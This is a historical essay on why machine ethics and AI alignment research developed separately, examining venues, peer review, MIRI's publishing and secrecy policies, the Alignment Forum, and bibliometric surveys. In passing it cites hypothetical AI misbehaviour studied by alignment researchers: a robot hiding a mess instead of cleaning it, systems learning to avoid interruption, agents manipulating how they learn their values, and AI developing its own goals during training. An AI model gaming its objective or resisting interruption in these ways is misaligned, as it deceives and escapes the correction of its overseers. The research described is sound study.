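| Nate Soares | Degree in computer science and economics, George Washington University; engineer at Google | MIRI |
| Paul Christiano | Mathematics, MIT; doctorate in computer science, Berkeley | OpenAI |
| Stuart Russell | Physics, Oxford; doctorate in computer science, Stanford | Computer science, Berkeley; CHAI |

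Yudkowsky, Shulman and Soares, the three of the six without doctorates, all worked for SIAI or MIRI. Yudkowsky is the only one of the six without a degree. An old version of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as mostly self-educated and says he was involved with the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. The title page of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, lists Shulman as a visiting fellow.

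Among alignment researchers, Bostrom and Shulman studied philosophy, while Soares, Christiano and Russell trained in computing. By 2016 Bostrom and Russell were the most prominent academics in the field. Machine ethics had much the same mixture, and the two Andersons who led it were a philosopher and a computer scientist. A difference in discipline therefore cannot explain why the two fields stayed apart. Researchers may still have learned to read different things within their disciplines, since Bostrom was not trained in robot ethics and Moor was not trained in forecasting.

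Low academic status could have held back MIRI's work, but it does not explain well why machine ethicists were distant from FHI and CHAI, whose directors worked at better-known universities than most machine ethicists did. Russell also gave Yudkowsky some standing by mentioning Friendly AI and citing him in the third edition (December 2009) of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig.

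### Mailing lists and institute reports

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity", a strategy for creating superhuman AI, to three futurist mailing lists. By September he had marked large parts of it obsolete. The SL4 mailing list opened in February 2000 and was the main place to discuss Friendly AI for several years.

Yudkowsky revised *Creating Friendly AI* in public. On 18 April 2001, after eight months' work, he announced an "open commentary" version in a message titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* and asked readers to check a list of frequently asked questions before sending comments. Six days later he made small corrections suggested by readers. He then split the text from a longer work, renamed and moved sections, added new ones, and released version 1.0 on 15 June. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction, had appeared on Ray Kurzweil's website in May.

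This was a form of review, and much quicker than a journal's. But according to the version history, suggestions led only to minor fixes, and nobody could require more. A journal would have objected to the length, which is close to 280 pages in MIRI's later edition. The draft also circulated first among transhumanists, so its readers already cared about the subject. The later edition opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology.

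The reference list in that edition has twenty entries, including six works of fiction and one article from an AI journal. None is about machine ethics, although Gips had written about ethical robots in 1991, and Allen, Varner and Zinser had published their article on artificial moral agents in 2000. A referee who knew those papers would probably have asked for them to be cited. The list was edited after 2001, since it includes an article from 2002 and a web address checked in 2012, but later editing is more likely to have added academic references than removed them.

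*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* came out in the same way in 2004. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. He proposed that the first powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were, and should act where those wishes agree. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

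Moral philosophers discuss views similar to the essay's as "ideal adviser" theories, which hold that a person's good is what a better-informed version of that person would recommend. The essay's content was therefore close to academic ethics, but an ethicist searching for the usual terms would not have found it.

Yudkowsky wrote that the text was current as of May 2004 and should remain so until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". He then added that the insight had taken two days. Someone who expects to revise a theory within weeks has good reason to avoid a journal that takes a year to publish it. Discussion took place on the SL4 email list, where Yudkowsky explained the proposal under its first name, "collective volition".

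The essay also contains a reason for paying little attention to machine ethics. Yudkowsky thought the hard part was designing a framework for an AI's goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought deciding what a Friendly AI should aim at was easier and less urgent, and wrote that "Arguing about Friendliness is easy, fun, and distracting." A researcher who agreed could skip papers on utilitarian or duty-based robots without being prejudiced against machine ethicists or having dealt with a hostile referee.

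### Blogs and votes

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote regularly. In late 2008 the two argued there over whether one AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook everyone else. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson was a professor and an FHI research associate, so blogging was not only for people who couldn't publish in journals.

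LessWrong opened in February 2009, with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias as its first material. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, which affected what other readers saw and counted toward the author's "karma", a public score. Editors also chose posts to feature. Votes and editors selected work and comments pointed out mistakes, which are some of the functions of a journal, but this happened only after publication. Readers also couldn't tell whether a vote came from an expert or a student.

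LessWrong could also help a career. SIAI reported that many members of its visiting fellows programme had first discovered the institute there. A post could therefore lead to paid research even if a philosophy department would have given it no credit, so a young alignment researcher had less reason to spend a year on a journal article.

From the mid-2010s, Christiano developed his ideas about alignment mainly in blog posts, though he had other options. As an undergraduate he had co-written a paper on network flow that won an award at a leading theory conference in 2011. One of his alignment ideas was to let a person answer hard questions with help from several copies of an AI assistant, train a new assistant to match the answers, and repeat the process with the improved version. He and two colleagues posted a paper on arXiv with experiments on this idea in October 2018, well after the blog's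 readers had become familiar with it. Speed and an audience that already knew the problem probably explain his choice of a blog better than lack of training or fear of referees.

### Small conferences, books and arXiv

Alignment researchers published in refereed venues before 2016, though often in ones connected to their own community. Ben Goertzel, who was research director at SIAI until 2010, helped start a conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. At the first conference, in Memphis in 2008, Steve Omohundro presented an early version of the argument about resources that Soares and Fallenstein later made. Yudkowsky and later MIRI researchers also presented papers in the series. Its referees did not regard superhuman AI as an absurd topic, but the series had little standing in mainstream computer science.

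Academic books were slower. Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" on SL4 in April 2002, and it appeared in 2007 in a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. A draft of his "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" is dated 31 August 2006. It came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. The same press published Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* soon afterwards.

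Yudkowsky had no degree, but a leading university press published him because one of the editors knew his work and wanted it. Getting published this way depended on personal connections, as it did with the Andersons' volume. Another collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (cover date 2012), included chapters by SIAI researchers. One of its four editors was James Moor, the philosopher from the machine ethics symposium.

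Bostrom published in ordinary academic venues throughout. *Minds and Machines* printed his article on the goals of superintelligent agents in a 2012 special issue, and Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*. An alignment argument could therefore appear in the same journal that had published the Andersons. But Bostrom was already an established philosopher, so his article does not show whether the journal would have accepted a similar paper from SIAI.

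In the mid-2010s MIRI increasingly used arXiv, a free preprint server whose moderators check that papers are on topic but do not referee them. The best-known result it posted there was logical induction (2016), a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI presented part of that work at the Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, an academic meeting, and announced it in the same notice as new posts on its own research forum (MIRI, 2017).

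### The Alignment Forum

By 2018 technical discussion was spread over company blogs, Christiano's blog, LessWrong and MIRI's forum. LessWrong developers Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock built the Alignment Forum to bring it together. They opened a test version in July and launched the site on 29 October.

They wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they thought a forum could review work faster and more thoroughly, and so help the field agree on its standards and methods. They aimed to coordinate many researchers from organisations with very different approaches. They also wanted posting to be easy, so anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop was suitable.

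The Forum selected who could post instead of selecting papers. It began with between 50 and 100 members, who could post whatever they liked. The developers planned to let a moderator from each of MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI invite more. Everything on the Forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote outsiders' good posts and comments to the Forum. Members' votes produced a separate karma score, so readers could distinguish the field's approval from that of the wider public.

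This design helped people without academic jobs, who could gain access through LessWrong without a degree. It was less helpful to machine ethicists, who had probably never posted on LessWrong and knew none of the moderators. One critic pointed out that anyone can submit a paper to a journal, whereas most people could not post directly to the Forum. The developers replied that academic discussion mostly happens in private and that the Forum had made much of it public.

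Thirty-four people invited to the test version answered a survey about how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theory of the sort MIRI and CHAI produced averaged 4.4, and machine learning work of the sort OpenAI and DeepMind produced averaged 4.2. Technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment averaged 2.2.

*Welcome & FAQ!* reports that in its first three years the Forum attracted several hundred contributors, about 2,000 posts and about 9,000 comments. Posts averaged between four and five comments each, more than the two or three reports a journal article usually gets, though a comment can be one line long and popular posts get a disproportionate share. *An Alignment Journal* later described the feedback as very uneven and said that all but the most popular work often lacked deep expert review.

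### Three years to a journal

"Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois, shows how much slower the academic route could be. MIRI announced the paper in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017). In the puzzle of the title, Death predicts whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and promises to meet you there, so fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs money and does not help.

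Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice would cause. Death has already made the prediction, so the choice cannot change it, and the theory often recommends the pointless journey. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world, and it fails in a different puzzle. A reliable predictor sends you a letter demanding money only if either your house has termites or you will pay, but not both. Under evidential theory, you should pay because paying is good evidence that there are no termites, although it does not remove them.

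Soares and Levinstein proposed functional decision theory, which evaluates each choice by what would happen if your decision procedure produced it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which city you will choose by working through the same procedure, so a different choice would also change the prediction. Death will therefore find you in either city, and you save the cost of the trip by staying where you are.

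Levinstein and Soares presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and added that philosophers had once voted the journal second best in their discipline. The paper appeared in May 2020, 38 months after it was announced in March 2017. The published abstract dropped the word "fatal" from the 2017 claim that the older theories faced "fatal counterexamples".

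Levinstein and Soares may have spent part of that time on revisions or on submissions to other journals. Such delays are common in philosophy, and not only for outsiders. But Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*, a longer account of the theory, had been on arXiv since October 2017, so people who followed MIRI online could read the argument well before it reached the journal.

A philosophy journal rejected that longer paper. One of its referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explained why in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors decided against another. Schwarz thought the theory gave "insane recommendations". He argued that if a blackmailer can ruin you unless you pay a dollar, you should pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who never pay rarely receive such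 threats. But he didn't consider his disagreement a reason to reject the paper, since he rarely found published papers convincing either.

As a referee, he objected to the quality of the argument. The paper relies on supposing that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition. He also found it unclear whether the theory was a rival to causal decision theory or a version of it. He granted that the paper made a significant point, but judged that it fell short on clarity, use of the existing literature and coherence of its arguments. MIRI had admitted in 2017 that nobody knew how to formalise the suppositions the theory needed.

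The two papers defended the same theory and shared an author, but only the one co-written by Levinstein, a professional decision theorist, was accepted. This fits both the training explanation, because Levinstein knew what philosophers expect, and the status explanation, because he had a university post. Schwarz knew who had written the paper he refereed, but his complaints are specific enough to check and would apply whoever had written it. The papers also differed in length and content, and the journals may have had different standards.

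The philosopher William MacAskill later noted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the LessWrong community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. He posted the critique on LessWrong to avoid further delay.

### Machine learning conferences from 2016

From 2016, more alignment research appeared at the leading machine learning conferences. That year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues presented a paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the largest, about a game in which a person and a robot both want the person's goals fulfilled but only the person knows what they are. Both do best when the person teaches and the robot watches and learns. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI presented a paper at another selective conference on how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid interruption.

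Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed at NIPS in 2017 how to train a system without writing down its goal. People watched pairs of short video clips of its behavior and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

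This change had a lot to do with who was doing the research. Doctoral students at Berkeley needed conference papers to get jobs, and researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had published at these conferences before they worked on safety. In 2016 MIRI also wrote a second research agenda on machine learning, though its staff continued to work mainly on theory.

The research had also changed. These papers offered theorems or experiments, usually with modest examples. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on arXiv. This widely read list of safety problems used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. The Andersons had made a similar decision about ten years earlier, when they limited their machine ethics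 work to practical problems.

Peer review was therefore no general barrier to alignment research once it looked like machine learning. Few of the earlier essays on superintelligence were peer reviewed, so it is unclear whether reviewers would have accepted them. Publishing at NIPS did not bring alignment researchers closer to machine ethicists, who were publishing in philosophy journals, engineering magazines and robotics proceedings.

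### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018, by contrast, Soares announced in *2018 update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall.

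One reason to withhold results was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers faster, so its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI would produce.

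Soares also believed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who worried about an idea's consequences tended to avoid having it, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would leave the room. These were their own impressions, and they had nothing to compare them against. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI was in a hurry. Soares compared its work at the time to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

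Soares, a MIRI researcher, discusses peer review only in a footnote, but there he calls the problem perhaps his main discomfort with academic papers. He knew of no AI venue for a paper about becoming "a little bit less confused" about something. Such a result often sounds obvious once stated and is hard to present as a practical advance. He apologised that his own academic papers had explained badly what he had been confused about. What he expected reviewers to like affected both what he wrote and whether he wanted to write it.

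Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get useful criticism from outside and to show donors what they were paying for. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted it years before, when it had less money and cared more about outreach.

The policy came too late to explain much of the gap before 2020, though MIRI had been cautious about releasing some earlier work. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute had checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with a decision theory that Yudkowsky first discussed publicly in 2009.

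There were exceptions. MIRI continued to list public work on the theory of agents and a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger and four others on AI systems that develop their own goals during training. The paper appeared in 2019 on arXiv and as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. When Hubinger joined MIRI later that year, he said his research would remain public by default.

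## Counts of papers and citations

Around 2020, several groups of researchers counted papers on AI safety or machine ethics. Their figures give a broader picture of where each field published than a few researchers' careers can, and some of their reference lists are long enough for a small check of who cited whom. None of the groups was trying to measure how separate machine ethics and alignment were, and most chose papers by rules that left out one field or the other.

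### A database of safety research

In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It was a side project, intended partly to help donors compare organisations. They tried to include all the work in traditional formats that seventeen organisations with some focus on safety produced between 2016 and 2020. The seventeen included MIRI, FHI, CHAI, CSER, FLI, DeepMind and OpenAI. This part of the database contains about 360 items. They collected another 570 or so less systematically, from earlier years, other organisations or informal formats such as blog posts.

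Riedel and Deibel included works that were written for researchers and contributed something substantial on safety. They did not require peer review, and they set the quality threshold low enough to admit anything arXiv would accept, though a blog post had to be fairly well known in the community. Most important here, a work had to be directly motivated by the problem of making transformative AI turn out well, so they rejected papers that someone would probably have written without that concern. They generally left out articles on the safety of self-driving cars and kept articles on the foundations of decision theory.

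Most machine ethics fails this test. The Andersons, for example, built programs for care robots because they expected people to use such robots soon, a reason that did not depend on anyone worrying about superintelligence. The database would therefore contain very little machine ethics even if the two groups had read each other's work regularly, so it cannot measure how separate the groups were.

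The search method favoured the same organisations. Riedel and Deibel asked them for lists of their work and looked through existing review articles. They had no efficient way to find unaffiliated researchers, and their list of organisations to ask included no machine ethics laboratory. As an example of the resulting bias, a machine learning researcher who commented on the release noted that the database included a 2019 paper on robust image recognition with DeepMind co-authors, but not another 2019 paper with the same first author and four times the citations. Riedel replied that both kinds of paper were borderline and that a stricter version would probably drop most of them.

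The commenter also suspected that people judging a paper's motive would rely on the reputation of the organisation behind it, and Riedel agreed that this could happen. If it did, an author's employer affected whether a paper was counted as safety research. This differs from the usual status explanation because the advantage would have gone to people at safety institutes, whatever their academic rank.

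Riedel and Deibel did not require a paper to mention transformative AI, because they wanted to include people at institutions where the subject would seem too strange. They evidently believed that some academics kept quiet about why they did their research. The Andersons remembered similar caution in machine ethics, but Riedel and Deibel's belief is weaker evidence because they held it as compilers, while the Andersons were recalling their experience as authors.

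The largest producers of technical safety papers were two university centres, CHAI and FHI, and two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI, which by then withheld most of its research, was not among them. When several organisations contributed to a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally. They sorted items into journal articles, conference papers, books, book sections, theses, manuscripts and white papers. White papers had an institution's endorsement but no outside review, so some items counted as "traditional format" were not refereed.

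### Papers and web posts in 2019 and 2020

The seventeen organisations produced 73 technical safety papers in traditional formats in 2019 and 50 in 2020. The database has 92 and 82 for all organisations. Most of the fall was in conference papers. Riedel and Deibel did not know the cause, but suggested the pandemic, a shift towards blog posts and slow reporting of recent work as possibilities.

They wrote that including web posts would make the numbers higher for 2020 than for 2019, with 125 "such papers" in 2019 and 161 in 2020. These figures could be totals of papers and posts, either for all organisations or for only the seventeen, or they could count posts alone. The implied number of posts differs greatly between these readings.

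| Meaning of 125 and 161 | Posts in 2019 | Posts in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and posts, all organisations | 33 (26% of the total) | 79 (49%) |
| Papers and posts, the seventeen organisations | 52 (42%) | 111 (69%) |
| Posts alone, added to papers from all organisations | 125 (58%) | 161 (66%) |

The first reading fits the wording best, because the sentence describes what happens when posts are included. The number of posts rose between the two years on every reading. How many posts there were in each year is much less certain, and the claim that "most alignment research appeared as blog posts" may or may not be true of this database in 2019.

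Riedel and Deibel called their selection of posts very haphazard. The Alignment Forum alone published about 2,000 posts in its first three years, so the database left out nearly all of them. Posts are also hard to compare with papers, since a typical post contains less research.

The dates are also imperfect, because Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus" therefore counts as a 2020 paper, although it had been available since 2017.

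### Alignment writing up to 2012

Riedel and Deibel found it too much work to cover the years before 2016 completely, partly because organisations had kept poor records. An older list, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, posted on LessWrong in about April 2012, helps to fill the gap. It covers writing that discusses at length either the danger from AI or possible solutions. Its 82 entries range from an 1863 newspaper article by Samuel Butler to ten works that were then forthcoming, and 68 of them date from 2000 or later.

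The table sorts those 68 by venue, alongside the 49 papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues collected for their 2020 survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*.

| Venue | AI risk, 2000 to 2012 | Machine ethics implementations, 1994 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and magazines | 22 | 16 |
| Conferences, workshops and symposia | 13 | 27 |
| Books and chapters | 18 | 5 |
| Reports by an institute or university | 8 | 1 |
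| Personal websites, blogs and unpublished drafts | 7 | 0 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded whole books and unpublished work. The first column suggests that early alignment research was not published only on its own websites, since SIAI's reports, personal sites and unpublished drafts make up 15 of the 68 works, or 22%. Including the period's forum and blog posts, nearly all of which the list omits, would raise that share a great deal.

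The list has only seven journal articles from 2000 to 2009, and four of those were in an online journal on Ben Goertzel's own website. The other three were by Bostrom, Hall and an academic named Perri 6, none of whom was on SIAI's staff. The list has eleven from 2010 onward, counting those still forthcoming. Five of these were in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The first was an article on the singularity by David Chalmers, already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, and the other four were part of a 2012 discussion of it. This suggests that a prominent philosopher could make the subject acceptable to a journal, although interest in it was growing anyway.

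None of the thirteen conference papers came from a leading AI or machine learning conference. Six were from the AGI series, four from conferences on computing and philosophy, and one from SIAI's own Singularity Summit. The other two were from a computer ethics conference and an AAAI symposium.

At least 14 of the 68 works appeared in places that machine ethicists used or edited. Three were in *Minds and Machines*, four were at the computing and philosophy conferences, one was Hall's chapter in the Andersons' volume, and five were in books that James Moor co-edited. Iva Smit, who wrote with Allen and Wallach, co-edited the 2003 volume in which Bostrom published an early paper on the ethics of advanced AI. A machine ethicist who followed the field's usual venues could therefore easily have found about a fifth of this literature.

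### Surveys of machine ethics

Tolmeijer's team, ethicists and computer scientists in Zurich, searched eight library databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "roboethics". The searches returned 706 results, including duplicates. The team excluded purely theoretical work and kept the 37 papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail for someone to build it. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that qualified, which brought the total to 49.

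The best survey of machine ethics rejected "Friendly AI" as a search term on the grounds that it described theoretical approaches, and so excluded alignment work for lacking implementations. The best database of alignment research excluded machine ethics because it had the wrong motive. Each rule was reasonable for its purpose, but a reader of both sources would see two literatures with almost nothing in common, partly because the compilers had separated them.

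The exclusion was not complete. One of the 49 papers is by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who presented it at a 2015 AAAI workshop on AI and ethics. It is about how to stop an agent from manipulating the process by which it learns its values.

Machine ethics papers were scattered across many venues. The 16 journal articles in the survey appeared in 14 journals, among them *Artificial Intelligence*, *Topics in Cognitive Science* and a journal of military simulation. Of the 17 conference papers, six were from three selective AI conferences (AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS), and five of those six dated from 2016 or later. Alignment papers became more common at other selective conferences at about the same time. None of the 49 works in the survey was from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences.

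Technique probably explains much of this. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* reports that logical reasoning was the most common method and that only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on machine learning. A program that derives permissible actions from rules would have been an unusual submission to NeurIPS, whoever wrote it. This supports a narrow version of the training explanation, that the relevant difference was between computer scientists who worked with logic and those who worked with learning systems.

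Tolmeijer and colleagues also found divisions within machine ethics. They called the field a "polycentric oligarchy", the sociologist Richard Whitley's term for a field made up of clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and have little contact with other clusters. They tentatively identified three clusters: people who worked on norms among several software agents, people who translated ethical theories into logic, and people who used modern learning methods. If machine ethicists in different clusters barely communicated, their distance from alignment researchers needs less explanation.

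Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no agreement on which ethical theory suited a given domain, which technique suited a given theory, or how to test the result objectively. An alignment researcher new to machine ethics would have had no standard method to learn or benchmark to test against.

The boundary between the two fields had moved by 2024, when Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik included "value alignment" among the search terms for their survey, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They treated it as one of several names that people used interchangeably for building ethics into machines. Their search found 605 papers, which they reduced to 62 according to their introduction, or 48 according to their description of the method. In many of the examples, they had trouble telling ethical behaviour from ordinary safe learning, such as keeping an agent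 out of forbidden squares on a grid. They warned that no review of machine ethics is likely to be exhaustive, because researchers publish in such a wide range of venues and the field's position relative to alignment is unclear.

### Studies that counted the fields together

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in three large databases, using searches broad enough to catch both fields. They adjusted the searches until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant. Of the papers they found, 48% were conference papers and 40% were journal articles. The number of papers had grown quickly since 2015.

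The study's search for "AI ethics" accepted any paper that contained "machine ethics", "friendly AI", or "superintelligence" together with "risk". It therefore counted papers on care robots and human extinction in the same total, which cannot be used to separate the two fields. The totals for technical safety are also a poor measure of alignment research, because they consist mainly of research on making ordinary AI systems easier to interpret. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249.

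The leading journals for AI ethics were *AI & Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, with 32 articles each, *Futures*, with 17, and *Minds and Machines*, with 16. Three of these four had published work by people from the 2005 symposium.

Juric and colleagues, who worked at an engineering faculty in Zagreb, noted that much of the interesting work had never been peer reviewed. They wrote that it was at best on a preprint server, and otherwise in blogs and the comments below them. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. The alignment community's habits could plausibly have had this effect, though Juric and colleagues gave no example of a reinvented idea.

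KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, sorts papers in Web of Science, an index of mostly journal articles, into small classes of related work. One class of 283 papers has a label that begins with "machine ethics". Its highest-ranked core article is a 2015 survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. The second is an argument that artificial moral agents are not feasible with foreseeable technology, and the third is an article on safety engineering for AGI, by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. In a later version of the class, with 316 papers, KTH lists six with an FHI address.

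So the two fields were not fully separate in indexed journals. The ranking depends partly on how many other papers in the class an article cites, and the Sotala and Yampolskiy survey cites 28. But some of those 28 may be about AI risk, since the class includes papers on that too. A small literature on AI risk may also have been grouped with machine ethics because nothing else in the index was closer.

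The index also contains only about 20% of the works cited by papers in the original class. It does not include SIAI reports or LessWrong posts. The gap looks narrowest where alignment researchers wrote for philosophy and ethics journals. Referees may have made them cite machine ethics, or the researchers who chose these journals may have already known the field. The papers in the class don't show which explanation is right.

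Tyagi and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Roboethics*, analysed 567 publications from 2005 to 2021. Annual output rose from about 7 in the early years to about 51 between 2017 and 2021. Journal articles made up 61% of the publications and conference proceedings 12%, whereas conference and workshop papers together made up more than half of the Zurich survey. People who discussed robots mostly wrote for journals, unlike those who built ethical machines, who mostly wrote for conferences and workshops. The publications also covered more than machine ethics, and the most cited article was about service robots in business.

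### A check of four reference lists

None of these studies counted citations between machine ethics and alignment, but four reference lists allow a rough check: those of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI risk bibliography, the Zagreb study and the Zurich survey. The last three are more informative than a typical research paper's list because their compilers were trying to cover a subject.

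In this check, each entry counts once, under its main subject, judged mostly from its title and venue. Alignment includes writing about the danger from advanced AI, and machine ethics includes writing about whether a machine can be moral. Machine ethics papers by SIAI's own researchers do not count as references to the other literature. Doubtful cases are in a separate column.

| List | Field | Entries | Other field, clear | Other field, doubtful |
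|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001, later edited) | Alignment | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| *AI risk bibliography (draft)* (2012) | Alignment | 82 | 4 | 3 |
| Juric and colleagues (2020) | AI safety | 56 | 2 | 3 |
| *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) | Machine ethics | 155 | 4 | 2 |

The four clear cases in the bibliography are a 1974 article in the journal *Ethics* on whether robots can be moral, Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, a conference paper on robot ethics that criticised Friendly AI, and Hall's chapter in the Andersons' book. The Andersons and Moor appear only as editors. The doubtful cases are two earlier works by Hall and "Ethical machines", a 1982 essay by the statistician I. J. Good.

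The clear cases in the Zurich survey are *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Armstrong's workshop paper and an article on values and alignment by Iason Gabriel of DeepMind. A paper on the limitations and risks of machine ethics is a doubtful case, as is one on whose values an AI should combine.

The categories are unstable even for one of the clear cases in the Zagreb study. In 2016 David Abel and two colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. Juric and colleagues list the paper as a survey of value alignment, while the Zurich team count it among their 49 implementations of machine ethics.

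Four lists are too few to give a citation rate for either field, and only one comes from machine ethics, so they cannot show which side neglected the other more. *Creating Friendly AI* was written before machine ethics was a named field, and the bibliography excluded most machine ethics by design. The check does show that each side knew some of the other's best-known work by 2020, but that this work made up a small part of what it cited. Counting every doubtful case as clear would not change that.

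Citations alone cannot establish how well researchers knew the other literature. The bibliography's compiler knew of machine ethics and excluded most of it by name, and the Zurich team did the same with Friendly AI. Researchers may also cite work without knowing it well. In the footnote that rejects "Friendly AI" as a search term, the Zurich team credit the phrase to "Yampolsky" but cite Yudkowsky's work for it.

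## Papers that tried to cross between the communities

A few authors wrote about superintelligence for machine ethicists, or sent alignment arguments to editors outside their own circle. Their papers are a more direct test of the three explanations than counts are, because in each case a particular author dealt with a particular editor or committee. Only a handful of these papers are documented well enough to follow what happened, and most of the authors had some connection with SIAI.

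### Hibbard and the 2005 symposium

Bill Hibbard had a doctorate in computer science from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and worked at its Space Science and Engineering Center. He was the main author of Vis5D, free software that turns data into 3D animations, and had already written a book on superintelligent machines.

Hibbard submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) to the symposium. He argued that very intelligent machines would end the rough equality of intelligence among people, and with it a long trend towards social equality. He called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives so that they would value the long-term happiness of every human. According to his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, the organisers rejected the paper but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract.

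One of the reviews survives because Hibbard put it online with his replies. The reviewer thought the background sections on mind and ethics contained many errors because they crammed in too much material, and found too many "false or questionable statements" in the rest of the paper. One was that intelligence is the ultimate source of power. Another was that politics must ultimately settle what machines value, which the reviewer questioned because few ethicists would settle a moral dispute by vote. The reviewer did not mention Hibbard's job or degree, and did not object to superintelligence as a subject.

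Hibbard answered that people rule over other species because they are more intelligent, and that democracies do settle important ethical questions politically, with ethicists advising. He also complained that the reviewer had given no example of an error in the background sections. They contain at least one, since Hibbard attributes *A Theory of Justice* to the philosopher R. M. Hare shortly after correctly naming John Rawls as its author.

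The reviewer made mistakes too. Hibbard had cited automatic weapons as dangerous machines that people agree to regulate, and the reviewer replied that the American gun lobby had stopped such regulation. Hibbard pointed out that US law severely restricts automatic weapons. The reviewer also asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness, and Hibbard said he had meant that they should. The paper does say what machines should value a little before the sentence the reviewer quoted, but that sentence reads like a prediction.

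Most of the review's objections are ones that someone trained in ethics might make to an author without that training. Hibbard drew on Hobbes, Hare and Rawls in discussing ethics, but did not connect his discussion to the work that Gips and Allen had already published on ethical machines. The review therefore gives some support to the explanation that differences in training kept the two literatures apart.

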